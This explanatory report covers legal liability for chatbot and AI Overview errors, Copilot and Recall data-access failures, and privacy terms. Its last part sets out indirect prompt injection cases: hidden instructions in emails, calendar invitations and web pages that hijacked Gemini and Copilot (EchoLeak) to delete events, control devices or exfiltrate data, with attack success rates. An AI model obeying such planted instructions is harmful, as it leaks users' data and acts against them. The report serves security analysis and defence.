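When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and the airline refused to give a partial refund.

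In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that the correct rule was available elsewhere on the site. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another, or why Moffatt should have known which part was accurate. It awarded him C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 including interest and fees.

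In effect, the tribunal treated carried-over trust as reasonable and made the company pay when its chatbot gave the customer wrong information. But a small-claims decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada argued its case poorly, relying on contract terms it did not produce. The chatbot also predates ChatGPT, so it was probably not a large language model.

A later case in Germany involved the subjects of an AI answer rather than a customer who relied on it. Google's AI Overviews had wrongly connected two Munich publishers with subscription scams, and on 28 May 2026 a regional court there issued an interim injunction against Google (Vetrugno, 2026, *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*). Germany's highest civil court had earlier treated search engines as only indirectly responsible for the results they list. According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on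 three grounds in Munich*, the Munich court reasoned that overviews contain new wording and claims found in no source, and that victims would otherwise have no remedy. Each further violation could cost Google up to €250,000.

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google repeated that "people can dig deeper and verify", an argument the court had already rejected. Google is contesting the ruling. Forrester's *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (2026) reports that by October a second German court had also treated AI answers as the platform's own speech. Forrester says a model can produce a false answer by combining true facts about different people or companies into a false statement about one of them.

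### Why a low error rate still matters

The harm an assistant does depends on how often it is wrong and how often people catch the mistake. If an unfamiliar chatbot gets 10% of answers wrong, and its wary users check half of its answers and catch every error in those, they are left with false answers 5% of the time. If an assistant in a trusted app gets only 4% wrong but its users check just 1% of its answers, they are left with false answers 3.96% of the time. Users of the second assistant are left with about four-fifths as many false answers, even though it makes less than half as many mistakes.

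An average score also doesn't show how unevenly a model can perform. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple questions, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models, all from OpenAI and Google, answered correctly 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers also estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly four times each, which takes 16 right answers in a row. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on a single try and 63.0% on the 16-answer measure.

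The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and got 16 in a row right 92.4% of the time. The second figure would have been about 70% if mistakes fell at random, but the model's mistakes were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every try. Asking again would not expose those mistakes, since the user would get another wrong answer.

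The test doesn't measure AI Overviews. The models had no access to search, 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading images, and the researchers chose questions that at least one model had already failed. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-try scores on the full set. But the results are relevant to how a company runs its assistant. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ran with less reasoning effort, its score for 16 correct answers fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A company that offers a free feature to a billion users has a strong reason to choose the faster, cheaper setting.

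### Warnings, links, styling and leaving subjects out

Small print is the easiest remedy to add and probably the weakest. Apple uses a red warning to ask readers to verify information, but they can only verify a summarised headline by opening the story, which the summary was supposed to save them from doing. The warning appears when people set up the feature, not when a false headline arrives. Google has said that AI Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice, but Gregory, in *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, found that the company played down its warnings that medical answers might be wrong.

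Source links can help people judge an AI's answers if they use them. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which an AI's explanations raised trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources helped people accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. Outside experiments, hardly anyone clicks the links. The chatbot Moffatt used linked to the correct rule, but the link didn't prevent the mistake. Links also help only if the cited page supports the answer. A company could check this automatically and leave out sentences the page doesn't support.

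Distinct styling, such as the italics Apple uses for its summaries, can keep readers from blaming the BBC for Apple's words. It doesn't help them spot false summaries, because the accurate ones are in italics too.

Leaving out a subject is the only one of these remedies that stops the false statement from appearing. While Apple's suspension lasted, its software could not generate a false BBC headline. This was easy for Apple because it could switch off a whole category of apps. Google has to recognise a sensitive subject from the wording of a search, and it leaves out such subjects inconsistently. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* found fewer overviews on politically sensitive topics, but Chapekis and colleagues cite a 2025 audit in which overviews appeared in 84% of results about baby care and pregnancy, often without medical safeguards. Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam (2026), in *Google's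 AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, found problems in the overviews that did appear on political subjects.

If Google removes AI answers from search, some people will miss a good answer and may land on a worse page. For a question about cancer treatment, Google could instead quote a passage from a hospital or health service. That would keep most of the convenience and let readers see whose advice it is.

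### Whether users learn how far to trust a feature

This carried-over trust may be temporary, because people may soon learn what a feature is good for, as they did with spellcheckers and satellite navigation. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites some evidence for this from research in which a model's observed accuracy affected how much ordinary people trusted it. Users should learn quickly when mistakes are visible and frequent. Someone whose assistant puts a dentist's appointment on the wrong day will probably check the next one.

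Users find it much harder to learn from an assistant's mistake when it stays hidden. Readers found out that the Mangione headline was false because he was in the news. A patient who cuts out fatty food after reading an overview may never connect the advice with its effect on their health. In the video experiment, people who received false answers stayed as confident as the other participants.

A good record on similar questions is also less informative than people might expect. In *Humanity's First Exam*, a model's failure on one question only weakly predicted failure on its close variants. People's sense of difficulty is a poor guide too, since the kinds of question that human testers found easiest, such as counting objects in a picture, were often among the hardest for the models. A company can also change the model without changing anything the user sees. By late 2025, a user could have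 learned that the sources under AI Overviews usually supported the answer, but this was less often true a few months later.

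## What data the assistant can reach

An assistant that can reach more of the host app's stored data can give more useful answers, but a fault can also expose more of that data. People can question an answer that looks wrong, but they seldom see which emails and files the assistant read to write it.

### How an assistant gets its access

The company that makes an assistant decides which data stores the assistant connects to, such as a mailbox or a photo library. Within those stores, the assistant usually has the same permissions as the user. An administrator, or sometimes the user, can then add rules that exclude particular items. Together, these settings determine the assistant's access scope.

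According to Microsoft, every Microsoft 365 Copilot prompt runs with the permissions of the person who typed it, so Copilot should never show people a document they couldn't open themselves. It can search a user's mail and their files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's online file stores. It can also read any file the user has open in Word or Excel, even one on a USB stick.

Inherited permissions are a loose limit when people can open more than they need for their work. In February 2024 an employee of the University of Agder in Norway discovered that open folders in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, contained personal data that many staff had no reason to see. The problem dated back to August 2018, when the university started using Teams. The European Data Protection Board's *Norwegian SA issues administrative fine to the University of Agder* reports that the documents covered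 about 16,000 people and included national identity numbers, special exam arrangements and an overview of refugees from Ukraine. Norway's regulator fined the university about €12,700.

The case involved folder settings, not AI. Employees could have found the documents with an ordinary search, yet the problem lasted five and a half years. An assistant makes such documents much easier to come across because it can search everything the user can open and summarize the results. Someone who asked about one student's exam arrangements might get details about several students.

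*Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), a report by Norway's data protection authority on a trial at the university NTNU, warned that Microsoft's Copilot would make weak access control a much bigger problem. NTNU decided it wasn't ready to introduce Copilot everywhere, partly because its files weren't in good enough order. At the time, customers also couldn't turn off Copilot's access to mailboxes. The regulator thought Microsoft probably saw unlimited mailbox access as a central feature, and said it was perhaps one of the things that worried organisations most.

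### What can happen to the data

When a user asks an assistant to summarise an email from a clinic, the software has to copy the email's text into the model's context. If the company did nothing else with the text, the only lasting copy would be the original email.

Most services also store the question and the answer so that the user can return to the conversation and the company can investigate faults. The stored copy may remain after the email is deleted, and other people may be able to open it. Copilot keeps a log of each user's exchanges, which NTNU's administrators could read. The Norwegian regulator thought this log would probably fall under a national ban on monitoring employees' use of electronic equipment, though an exception for running the network might apply.

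Some companies have staff or contractors read a sample of conversations to check the quality of the answers. A stranger can then read the clinic's email, even if the company has removed the user's name. A company may also train a later model on the conversations. It can't easily remove the text from a trained model, and models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data.

Companies can use an email for advertising without any person reading it. Software can infer from the email that the user has a certain illness and choose advertisements to match, much as Snap looks for signs of commercial interest in My AI queries. An assistant with tools can also act on what it reads, for instance by cancelling a medical appointment. A mistaken cancellation affects the clinic as well as the user.

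Companies often make a promise about only one of these uses. A company can store summaries of people's email for years and still truthfully say that it doesn't train models on that email.

### Confidential emails in Copilot Chat

Employers can restrict what Copilot reads with sensitivity labels, which are tags on files and emails that specify how software should handle them. For example, an administrator can write a data loss prevention (DLP) rule that forbids Copilot from processing anything labeled "Confidential". Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) shows how Copilot should respond when such a rule applies. The author sent a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny" and asked Copilot Chat, the suite's general chat window, about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal email but couldn't disclose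 the contents.

By the time of that test, Microsoft had repaired a fault that made the rule fail. In January 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders of customers who had set up the rule correctly. Customers reported the problem on 21 January. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" in a service advisory on 3 February, and by 10 February it was rolling out a repair that it expected to complete by 24 February. CPO Magazine's *Bug in Copilot AI Tool Creates Summaries of Confidential Emails* dates the first wide press report to 18 February, four weeks after the first complaints.

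Windows Central's *Microsoft 365's buggy Copilot 'Chat' has been summarizing confidential emails* (2026) noted that Microsoft hadn't disclosed how many users the fault affected. They may have included health workers, since CX Today's *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* says Britain's National Health Service reportedly logged the problem on its support portal. The fault could also be older than the first complaint. Office 365 for IT Pros asked whether it had always existed or came in with a later change, and wanted Microsoft to publish an explanation. The site also questioned Microsoft's testing, since confidential messages end up in Sent Items, which a tester could check in minutes.

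In its defence, Microsoft told the security news site BleepingComputer that nobody had gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (Underhill, 2026) quotes the statement. It is probably accurate, because people's Sent Items and Drafts mostly contain mail they wrote themselves, and Copilot still applied each user's permissions. The fault was therefore much less serious than one that showed employees their colleagues' mail.

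TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* called the statement true but irrelevant, because the customers' rules covered what the AI could process, not what the user could open. That objection is sound. A law firm, for instance, might promise a client that no AI will process its papers, and a summary would break that promise even if only the client's own lawyer read it. Summaries are also easier to share than the emails they are based on. An employee who asks for a project update and pastes it into a message to a supplier may not notice that one sentence came from a confidential draft.

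Microsoft's defence would be weaker for assistants that answer a group. Channel Agent, which answers questions in a Teams channel, checks whether the person asking has permission to use a file but doesn't check the other members' permissions. Microsoft acknowledges that the agent could summarise documents that some people in the channel can't open. The person asking gets a warning, and administrators can turn the agent off, but they can't use a data loss prevention (DLP) rule to keep the agent away from labelled files.

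### Why labels worked in some apps and not in others

"Copilot" features appear in many programs, which don't all access documents in the same way. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends DLP Policy for Copilot to Office Apps* (2025) explains that each app must check whether a rule exists and which labels it covers. Microsoft had to add this check to Word, Excel and PowerPoint separately, after it worked in Copilot's chat. A new app or an overlooked folder can therefore leave a gap even when the administrator has configured everything correctly.

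Until 2026, rules that blocked Copilot from processing files with certain sensitivity labels also had no effect on files stored on a user's own computer. The service behind Copilot looked up a file's label through its SharePoint or OneDrive address, which a local file doesn't have. In *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files* (2026), a notice to customers published on 19 February, Microsoft said that the Office apps would now read the label themselves and pass it to the service. Microsoft first planned to start in late March, then moved the date to mid-April, and changed the timetable again on 9 June.

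Some of the confusion comes from an older setting, introduced in mid-2024, that stops Word, Excel and PowerPoint from sending a labelled file to Microsoft's analysis services, which disabled Copilot inside those programs. Copilot Chat, however, finds documents through a search index covering the whole organisation, not through Word. Practical 365's *Blocking Access to File Content in Different Ways* describes a test of the setting in which, once the index had updated, the chat could find documents the tester thought he had blocked. Microsoft's documentation stated this limit, but an employee who saw Copilot greyed out in Word could easily have assumed that the file was safe from Copilot everywhere.

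Even when it works properly, the data loss prevention (DLP) rule for labelled items doesn't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 1 January 2025. DLP also can't scan files that users upload into a prompt. If an administrator labels a whole team "Confidential", the team's chat messages don't inherit the label, so a summary of them appears unlabelled.

Encryption is a firmer barrier. If a label encrypts a document and lets colleagues view it but not copy from it, Copilot will link them to the document without summarising it. The person who applied the encryption always keeps the right to copy, so Copilot could still use the document when answering that person.

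### Windows Recall

Copilot searches material that people or their colleagues chose to save, while Windows Recall creates a new store of data. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds, keeps the screenshots on the user's computer, and uses models that run there to make them searchable. This could help anyone who loses track of things, since they can ask for "the blue sofa I saw last week" without remembering the website.

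Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and said it would store its data locally and encrypt it. Critics pointed out that its screenshots would capture whatever was on the screen, such as bank details and messages the sender expected to disappear. Early in June the security researcher Alexander Hagenah released a small tool, TotalRecall, that copied the entire record from a test version, whose database was unencrypted. On 14 June, four days before the planned launch, Microsoft postponed Recall so that volunteers in its Windows testing programme could try it first.

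The redesign Microsoft presented that September addressed most of these complaints. Microsoft made Recall opt-in and let users uninstall it. It also encrypted the database and required a face or fingerprint sign-in through Windows Hello. Recall was limited to newer computers with encrypted drives and a chip able to run the models.

Some developers still didn't want Recall to capture their apps. In May 2025 the encrypted messenger Signal began hiding its window from screen capture on Windows 11 by default, using a technique meant for copyrighted video. Signal's developers complained that Microsoft had given them no proper tool for this. The browser Brave and the ad blocker AdGuard added their own blocks in July. A messenger can only partly protect its users this way, because the person they are writing to may read the same messages on an unprotected screen.

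Hagenah produced a new version of his tool in 2026. Recall now keeps its data in an enclave, a protected part of the system that decrypts content after the user signs in and passes it to an ordinary Windows program. iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* describes how the tool inserts code into that program and requests the decrypted content from Recall, without needing administrator rights. Hagenah wrote that the enclave is strong but the program receiving its data is poorly protected. Microsoft replied that the attack stays within Recall's documented security design, since it requires local access as the logged-in user.

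Microsoft has a point. Malicious software running under a user's account can already read that person's files and watch the screen from then on. But Recall could also let it see what the person did before the infection. The redesign protects well against someone who steals a switched-off laptop, but less well against software the owner has been tricked into running.

Microsoft's plans for Recall changed during 2026. Early in the year, Windows Central's *You won* reported that the company was rethinking the feature as part of cutting back on AI buttons in Windows. By October it was testing Project Pantheon, an app that lets people save chosen content and search it later. The app doesn't record the screen automatically, according to Huculak (2026) in *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*. TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall*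 doubted that a similar feature, Context Vault, would win over people who dislike AI. Microsoft has not dropped Recall, and *Windows 11* (2026), a German news report from November, expected the company to offer it more widely after further changes. In August, ChatGPT's Mac app also gained an optional feature that records the user's computer activity, which Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac* compared with Recall.

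### Assistants in encrypted chats

Signal and WhatsApp use end-to-end encryption. The sender's phone scrambles each message with keys that only the participants' devices hold, so the company carrying the message can't read it. A language model needs readable text, so before an assistant can summarise a chat, one participant's device has to unscramble the messages and pass them to the model.

If the model runs on the user's device, no new company sees the encrypted chat. If it runs on an ordinary server, the app sends readable text to the company that runs the model, even though the encryption between participants still works. In a group of 20, one member who asks a cloud assistant for a summary may send it messages from the other 19, who have no say. A cloud assistant that helps write a message also receives readable text, because the draft goes to the model before the phone encrypts the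 finished message.

A phone's built-in assistant can also interact with a separate messaging app. In July 2025 Google let Gemini send WhatsApp messages on Android even for people who had stopped Gemini from saving their activity. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argues that Google and Apple give users too little control over how such assistants handle secure chats. It has asked both companies for a permission setting that blocks the assistant from a particular app, a mode that processes text only on the device, and clearer information about what data leaves the phone.

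Meta's attempt at a compromise for WhatsApp is a system called Private Processing, which it announced in April 2025 and first used for message summaries. The phone sends its request through another company's relay, which hides the user's internet address from Meta. Before sending any messages, the phone checks which software the server is running. The server's chip signs a fingerprint of that software, and the phone compares it with a public list. The phone then opens an encrypted connection to a sealed virtual machine, which writes the summary and, according to Meta, keeps no copy of the messages.

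| Where the model runs | Who could read the messages | What the user has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the phone | Nobody new | The phone's own security | Smaller models, newer phones |
| Private Processing | Nobody, if the seal holds | The chip's protections and Meta's software | Complexity, and few people able to check it |
| Ordinary cloud | The company running the model | The company's policies and staff | Privacy |

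Private Processing protects chats better than an ordinary server, where only company policy keeps employees from reading them, but not as well as leaving the messages on the phone. In October 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could use equipment costing less than $1,000 to extract secrets from the protected areas of recent Intel and AMD chips. Meta controls access to its data centres, so users would depend partly on its physical security as well as its cryptography. The system also doesn't cover ordinary conversations through the Meta AI button, which go to Meta in readable form.

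On-device models have improved quickly, and a short summary doesn't need the largest model available. But cheap or old phones may be unable to run these models. If a company offered only on-device summaries, people with those phones would lose the feature. If it sent only their messages to the cloud, they would get less privacy than people with better phones.

### Google's and Meta's terms

Once a conversation reaches an ordinary server, the company's terms govern what happens to it. Google revised its terms for the Gemini app in September 2025, and Meta changed how it uses conversations with Meta AI that December.

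| Use of conversations | Gemini app | Meta AI |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | 18 months unless the user picks another period, or up to 72 hours with activity saving off | No fixed period, but users can delete chats |
| Human review | Reviewers read a sample, which Google keeps for up to three years apart from the user's account | Meta's terms allow staff and contractors to read chats |
| Training | Yes, for adults who leave activity saving on | Yes, though people in the EU can object |
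| Advertising | Google said it did not use chats to choose advertisements | Meta uses chats to choose advertisements and posts, outside the EU, the UK and South Korea |

Google gives users more control, since turning off a single setting limits both storage and training. But that setting is on by default for adults, and deleting a conversation doesn't remove a copy that a reviewer has already received. The Gemini app also has different terms from Gemini inside Gmail. Google said in November 2025 that it didn't train its Gemini model on people's email. Few users are likely to know which terms apply to which version of Gemini.

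Meta says it doesn't use sensitive subjects such as health, religion and politics to choose ads. Its software still has to recognise those subjects, and it can be hard to decide whether a question about wheelchair ramps or halal restaurants counts as one. People can stop Meta from using their chats for advertising only by not using the assistant.

Employers usually get stricter terms than consumers, but data retention can be a problem for them too. The consultancy Privacy Company assessed Microsoft 365 Copilot for SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch universities and schools. In *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025), it rated two risks as medium and nine as low, after finding four high risks the year before. One of the medium risks was that Microsoft kept technical data about people's use of Copilot for 18 months, with codes in place of names. SURF advised its members to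 use Copilot sparingly. In *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser), Microsoft reported that a reassessment in May 2026 had not changed this advice.

### Private chats in a public feed

In April 2025 Meta released a separate Meta AI app, which people could sign in to with their Facebook or Instagram accounts. It included a public feed called Discover, where users could post their conversations with the assistant. By June journalists were finding posts that their writers almost certainly had not meant to publish. People had asked about embarrassing medical symptoms, tax evasion and legal trouble. Some posts included home addresses, and many showed the name or picture from the person's social media profile.

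Meta pointed out that chats were private by default and that users had to press a share button and then a second button to post them. Nothing had leaked in the technical sense, but many users evidently didn't understand where the post would go. In most apps, "share" opens a menu where the user picks a recipient, and people don't expect a conversation with a chatbot to have an audience. Meta soon added a warning that posts were public.

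The warning appeared just before the person published something, which makes it more useful than a general notice during sign-up. Meta could also have hidden the user's name by default or left out the public feed. The feed gave Meta free examples of what the assistant could do and gave new users ideas, but it could have done both without including anyone's medical questions.

### Rival assistants on Android

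The data and apps an assistant can reach also affect competition. Gemini can work with other apps on an Android phone in ways that a rival's assistant can't, so the rival may be less useful even if its model is just as good. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission decided that Google must give rival assistants the same access on Android as its own. The decision applies the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to competitors.

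The Commission's argument about choice is strong. If only Google's assistant can read the screen or send a message on request, Google's control of the phone gives it an advantage in the market for assistants. People who distrust Google's terms would have to accept them or give up those functions. If other assistants had the same access, people could pick one that stores less data or shows no advertisements, and rivals would have a reason to compete on privacy.

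Google warned in January, when the Commission opened the case, that further rules could compromise users' privacy and security. The risk is real, since deep access lets an assistant see messages and bank balances, and a small company may protect this data less well than Google does. Someone who tries four assistants could give four companies that access, and each additional company is another place from which outsiders might steal data.

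But the same argument applies in part to Gemini. If reading the whole screen is too dangerous for a carefully checked rival, users may reasonably ask why Google's assistant should do it without similar limits. The Digital Markets Act lets Google take strictly necessary and proportionate measures to protect the integrity of the phone's software. For example, Google could require rivals to pass a security check, as long as it didn't use the check to keep competitors out. Android could protect users better by asking about each kind of access separately, in the same words for every assistant including Gemini, so that a user could let an assistant set alarms without letting it read messages. This would add some tiresome prompts, and Gemini would lose the convenience of having its permissions already in place.

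### Narrower access and its costs

An assistant can ask for permission for each task. The user attaches one email or selects one folder, and the assistant loses access once it has answered. Project Pantheon similarly saves only what people choose. Per-task permission works well when users know which document they need, but it helps little when they have forgotten where a figure came from, and finding it is one of the best reasons to have an assistant that searches everything.

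Checking a file before retrieving it requires less of the user. According to Microsoft, when someone refers to another file in a Copilot prompt, the software first checks the data loss prevention (DLP) rules. If they block the file, it shows an apology without fetching it. This is safer than letting the model read the file and then filtering its answer, because a model can't reveal text that never entered its context. But the check works only if someone has labelled the file correctly and the software applies the rule in every folder. An employer could test whether the rule is applied everywhere by placing an invented confidential email in each folder and running a script that queries Copilot about it every day. Office 365 for IT Pros once ran a similar test with Project Bunny.

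Stricter blocks can turn off other features along with the assistant. In May 2026 Microsoft announced that it was widening the older label setting to cover all online services that analyse text in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Extends Sensitivity Label Block for Connected Services* (2026) points out that the setting also disables suggested replies in Outlook and text predictions in Outlook and Word. In classic Outlook, it also stops some warnings that a message may break the company's rules on leaks. Administrators can configure the setting only by typing commands, so a small firm without an IT specialist will probably never find it.

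Employers can also hide whole SharePoint sites from Copilot. This is easy if sensitive documents are all in a few places, but they tend to spread. The Norwegian regulator suggested considering narrower products instead, such as a transcription tool or a chatbot limited to selected and checked sources. A university could give its staff a chatbot that reads only the published exam regulations. This chatbot couldn't reveal a student's special arrangements, but it also couldn't help the exams office find that student's last email.

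## Hostile instructions hidden in emails, invitations and web pages

Unlike a chatbot that reads only published exam regulations, an assistant in an email program reads text from strangers all day, because anyone who knows a user's address can send an email. Some of these emails may contain a prompt injection, which is text written so that the model treats it as an instruction.

### Why a host app makes it worse

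*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of prompt injection. In direct injection, the person typing to the model supplies the hostile text. In indirect injection, the text is in an email, document or web page that the app adds to the context, and the victim is the user. Text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot may be dangerous in an assistant that can change a database.

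The user may never see the instructions. Microsoft (2025) gives the example of white letters on a white background, though plain visible text can work too. In a harmless demonstration described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) gave two AI assistants an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth that only software could read. Both noticed something odd about the document but solved the sixth problem anyway.

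A separate chatbot mainly reads what its user types or pastes, while an assistant built into another app also reads what other people send. OpenAI's own tests suggest that this adds risk. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but 3.77% of attacks hidden in outside content. The two tests used different attacks, so these rates are only roughly comparable.

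Browsers expose AI assistants to even more outside text. Anthropic, which sells a browser assistant, points out that every page, advertisement and embedded document could carry hostile instructions. A browser assistant can also fill in forms, click buttons and download files, often on sites where the user is already logged in.

### What data theft requires

The programmer Simon Willison (2025) uses the phrase "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make data theft possible: the system can read private data, it takes in text from an attacker, and it can send data out. An email program meets all three when it has an assistant with access to the whole mailbox.

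Suppose a stranger's email contains a hidden request for the user's bank details. Any one of three limits blocks the theft, even if the model would follow the request. The assistant could skip mail from strangers, so the request never reaches the model. It could be allowed to read only that one email, so there are no bank details in the context to steal. Or it could have no way to send a message, load a picture or show a link, so the details can't reach the attacker.

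Other kinds of harm are possible under fewer conditions. To mislead someone with a false summary, an attacker needs only a model that reads the email and a user who believes the summary. Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on the web. When someone clicked a button, the instructions were meant to make the assistant remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. This could bias later advice on health or money without taking any data.

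Criminals have also started to use hidden instructions. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant.

### Calendar invitations and Gemini

Strangers can also put text in a person's calendar by sending invitations. In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) tested whether such text could take control of Google's Gemini assistants, including the web app, the mobile app and the Gemini version of Google Assistant. Using only their own accounts, they put hostile text in invitations, emails and shared documents, then asked the assistant ordinary questions, such as what meetings were coming up.

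The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks of five types.

| What the hostile text did | Harm demonstrated |
|---|---|
| Changed the current conversation | Offensive content, spam, phishing |
| Changed the assistant's long-term memory | Disinformation |
| Misused a tool | Deleted calendar events |
| Started another Google agent | Opened windows, turned on a boiler, controlled lights |
| Started another app or the browser | Located the user, streamed video of the user, took emails and meeting details, downloaded a file, spread the attack further |

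Nassi and colleagues scored the risks by adapting a cybersecurity standard that carmakers use. They rated each attack's impact on money, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept the worst rating. For likelihood, they averaged six scores from 0 to 3 for factors such as the skill and equipment an attacker needs and how much the victim has to do. They then combined impact and likelihood in a grid, which placed 73% of the threats between "high" and "critical".

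These likelihood scores measure how easy an attack is, not how often anyone attempts it. The attacks were easy because an attacker needed only an ordinary computer and the victim's email address, with no access to the inside of Google's system.

The researchers told Google about the attacks on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. By late June, Google had made the assistants ask for confirmation before more of their sensitive actions, tightened how they handled links, and added classifiers to detect hostile instructions. Google thanked the researchers in a statement but called their techniques "theoretical", although they had filmed the attacks on working accounts.

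Nassi and colleagues also estimated the effect of a fuller set of defences, including one that would stop the assistant from launching agents after it had read outside text. They estimated that the whole set would lower every risk to "medium" or below. The set was the researchers' own and only partly overlaps with Google's changes. The six likelihood scores (1, 1, 3, 0, 0 and 2) averaged 1.17, just below the 1.2 threshold for "moderately likely", so one more point on any of them would have put the theft of emails back at "high".

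### EchoLeak

EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Labs reported to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the researchers' account. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve that email along with the company's own data and follow the instructions. Its answer could then make the employee's browser send some of the data to the attacker.

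The flaw could expose anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and any files or messages it had fetched. Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click a link. But the attack worked only if the employee asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

Microsoft already had several barriers against this kind of attack. A classifier looked for injected instructions, Copilot removed outside links from its answers, and the page could load images only from approved sites. The researchers found a gap in each. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, also describes the attack as a chain of bypasses. According to Ravia, no setting available to a customer's administrator would have prevented it.

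Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft's brief advisory, quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, described "AI command injection" that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Customers didn't need to do anything to get the fix, and there was no evidence that anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

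Aim Labs sells protection against such attacks, so it had a reason to stress how serious the flaw was. But Microsoft's repair and the severity score support its main point. When Copilot's sensitivity labels later failed, employees saw summaries of mail they could already open, whereas EchoLeak could have sent data to a stranger.

### Attack success rates in 2026

The largest public test of indirect prompt injection found weaknesses in all 13 models, although it was not fully independent because OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped design it. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reported on the test, a competition run by the security company Gray Swan with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. Participants had to hijack an agent without the user noticing, and 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks (Dziemian, 2026, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never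 Know*). NIST, the American standards agency, said the risk was growing as people gave agents more work involving emails and websites.

Most newer figures come from the companies that sell the assistants. The main sources are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, and, for Gray Swan's tests of Claude, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

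| Model | Test | Attack success rate | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Automated attacks in outside content | 3.77% | OpenAI, the seller |
| GPT-6 Astra | Automated attacks in outside content | 0.21% | OpenAI, the seller |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | At least one success in 15 tries | 27.0% | Gray Swan with OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | At least one success in 15 tries | 8.5% | Gray Swan with OpenAI |
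| Claude Opus 4.8 | After 15 tries | 5.5% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | After 15 tries | 2.0% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser attacks, no added safeguards | 3.8% | Anthropic, the seller |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser attacks, all safeguards | 0% | Anthropic, the seller |
| Claude Fable 5 | Browser attacks, all safeguards | 0.3% | Anthropic, the seller |

Newer models clearly resist these attacks better, but it is harder to say how safe any of them is. In OpenAI's in-house test of GPT-6 Astra, 0.21% of tries succeeded. If each try were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 3% of the time, but the figure in Gray Swan's test was 8.5%. One likely reason for the gap is that OpenAI ran the in-house test with GPT-Red, the same automated attacker it had trained the model to resist.

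Test results can depend heavily on who or what carries out the attacks. In an earlier comparison by OpenAI, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human testers in 13%. A low success rate for human testers may therefore mean only that they missed the attacks that work.

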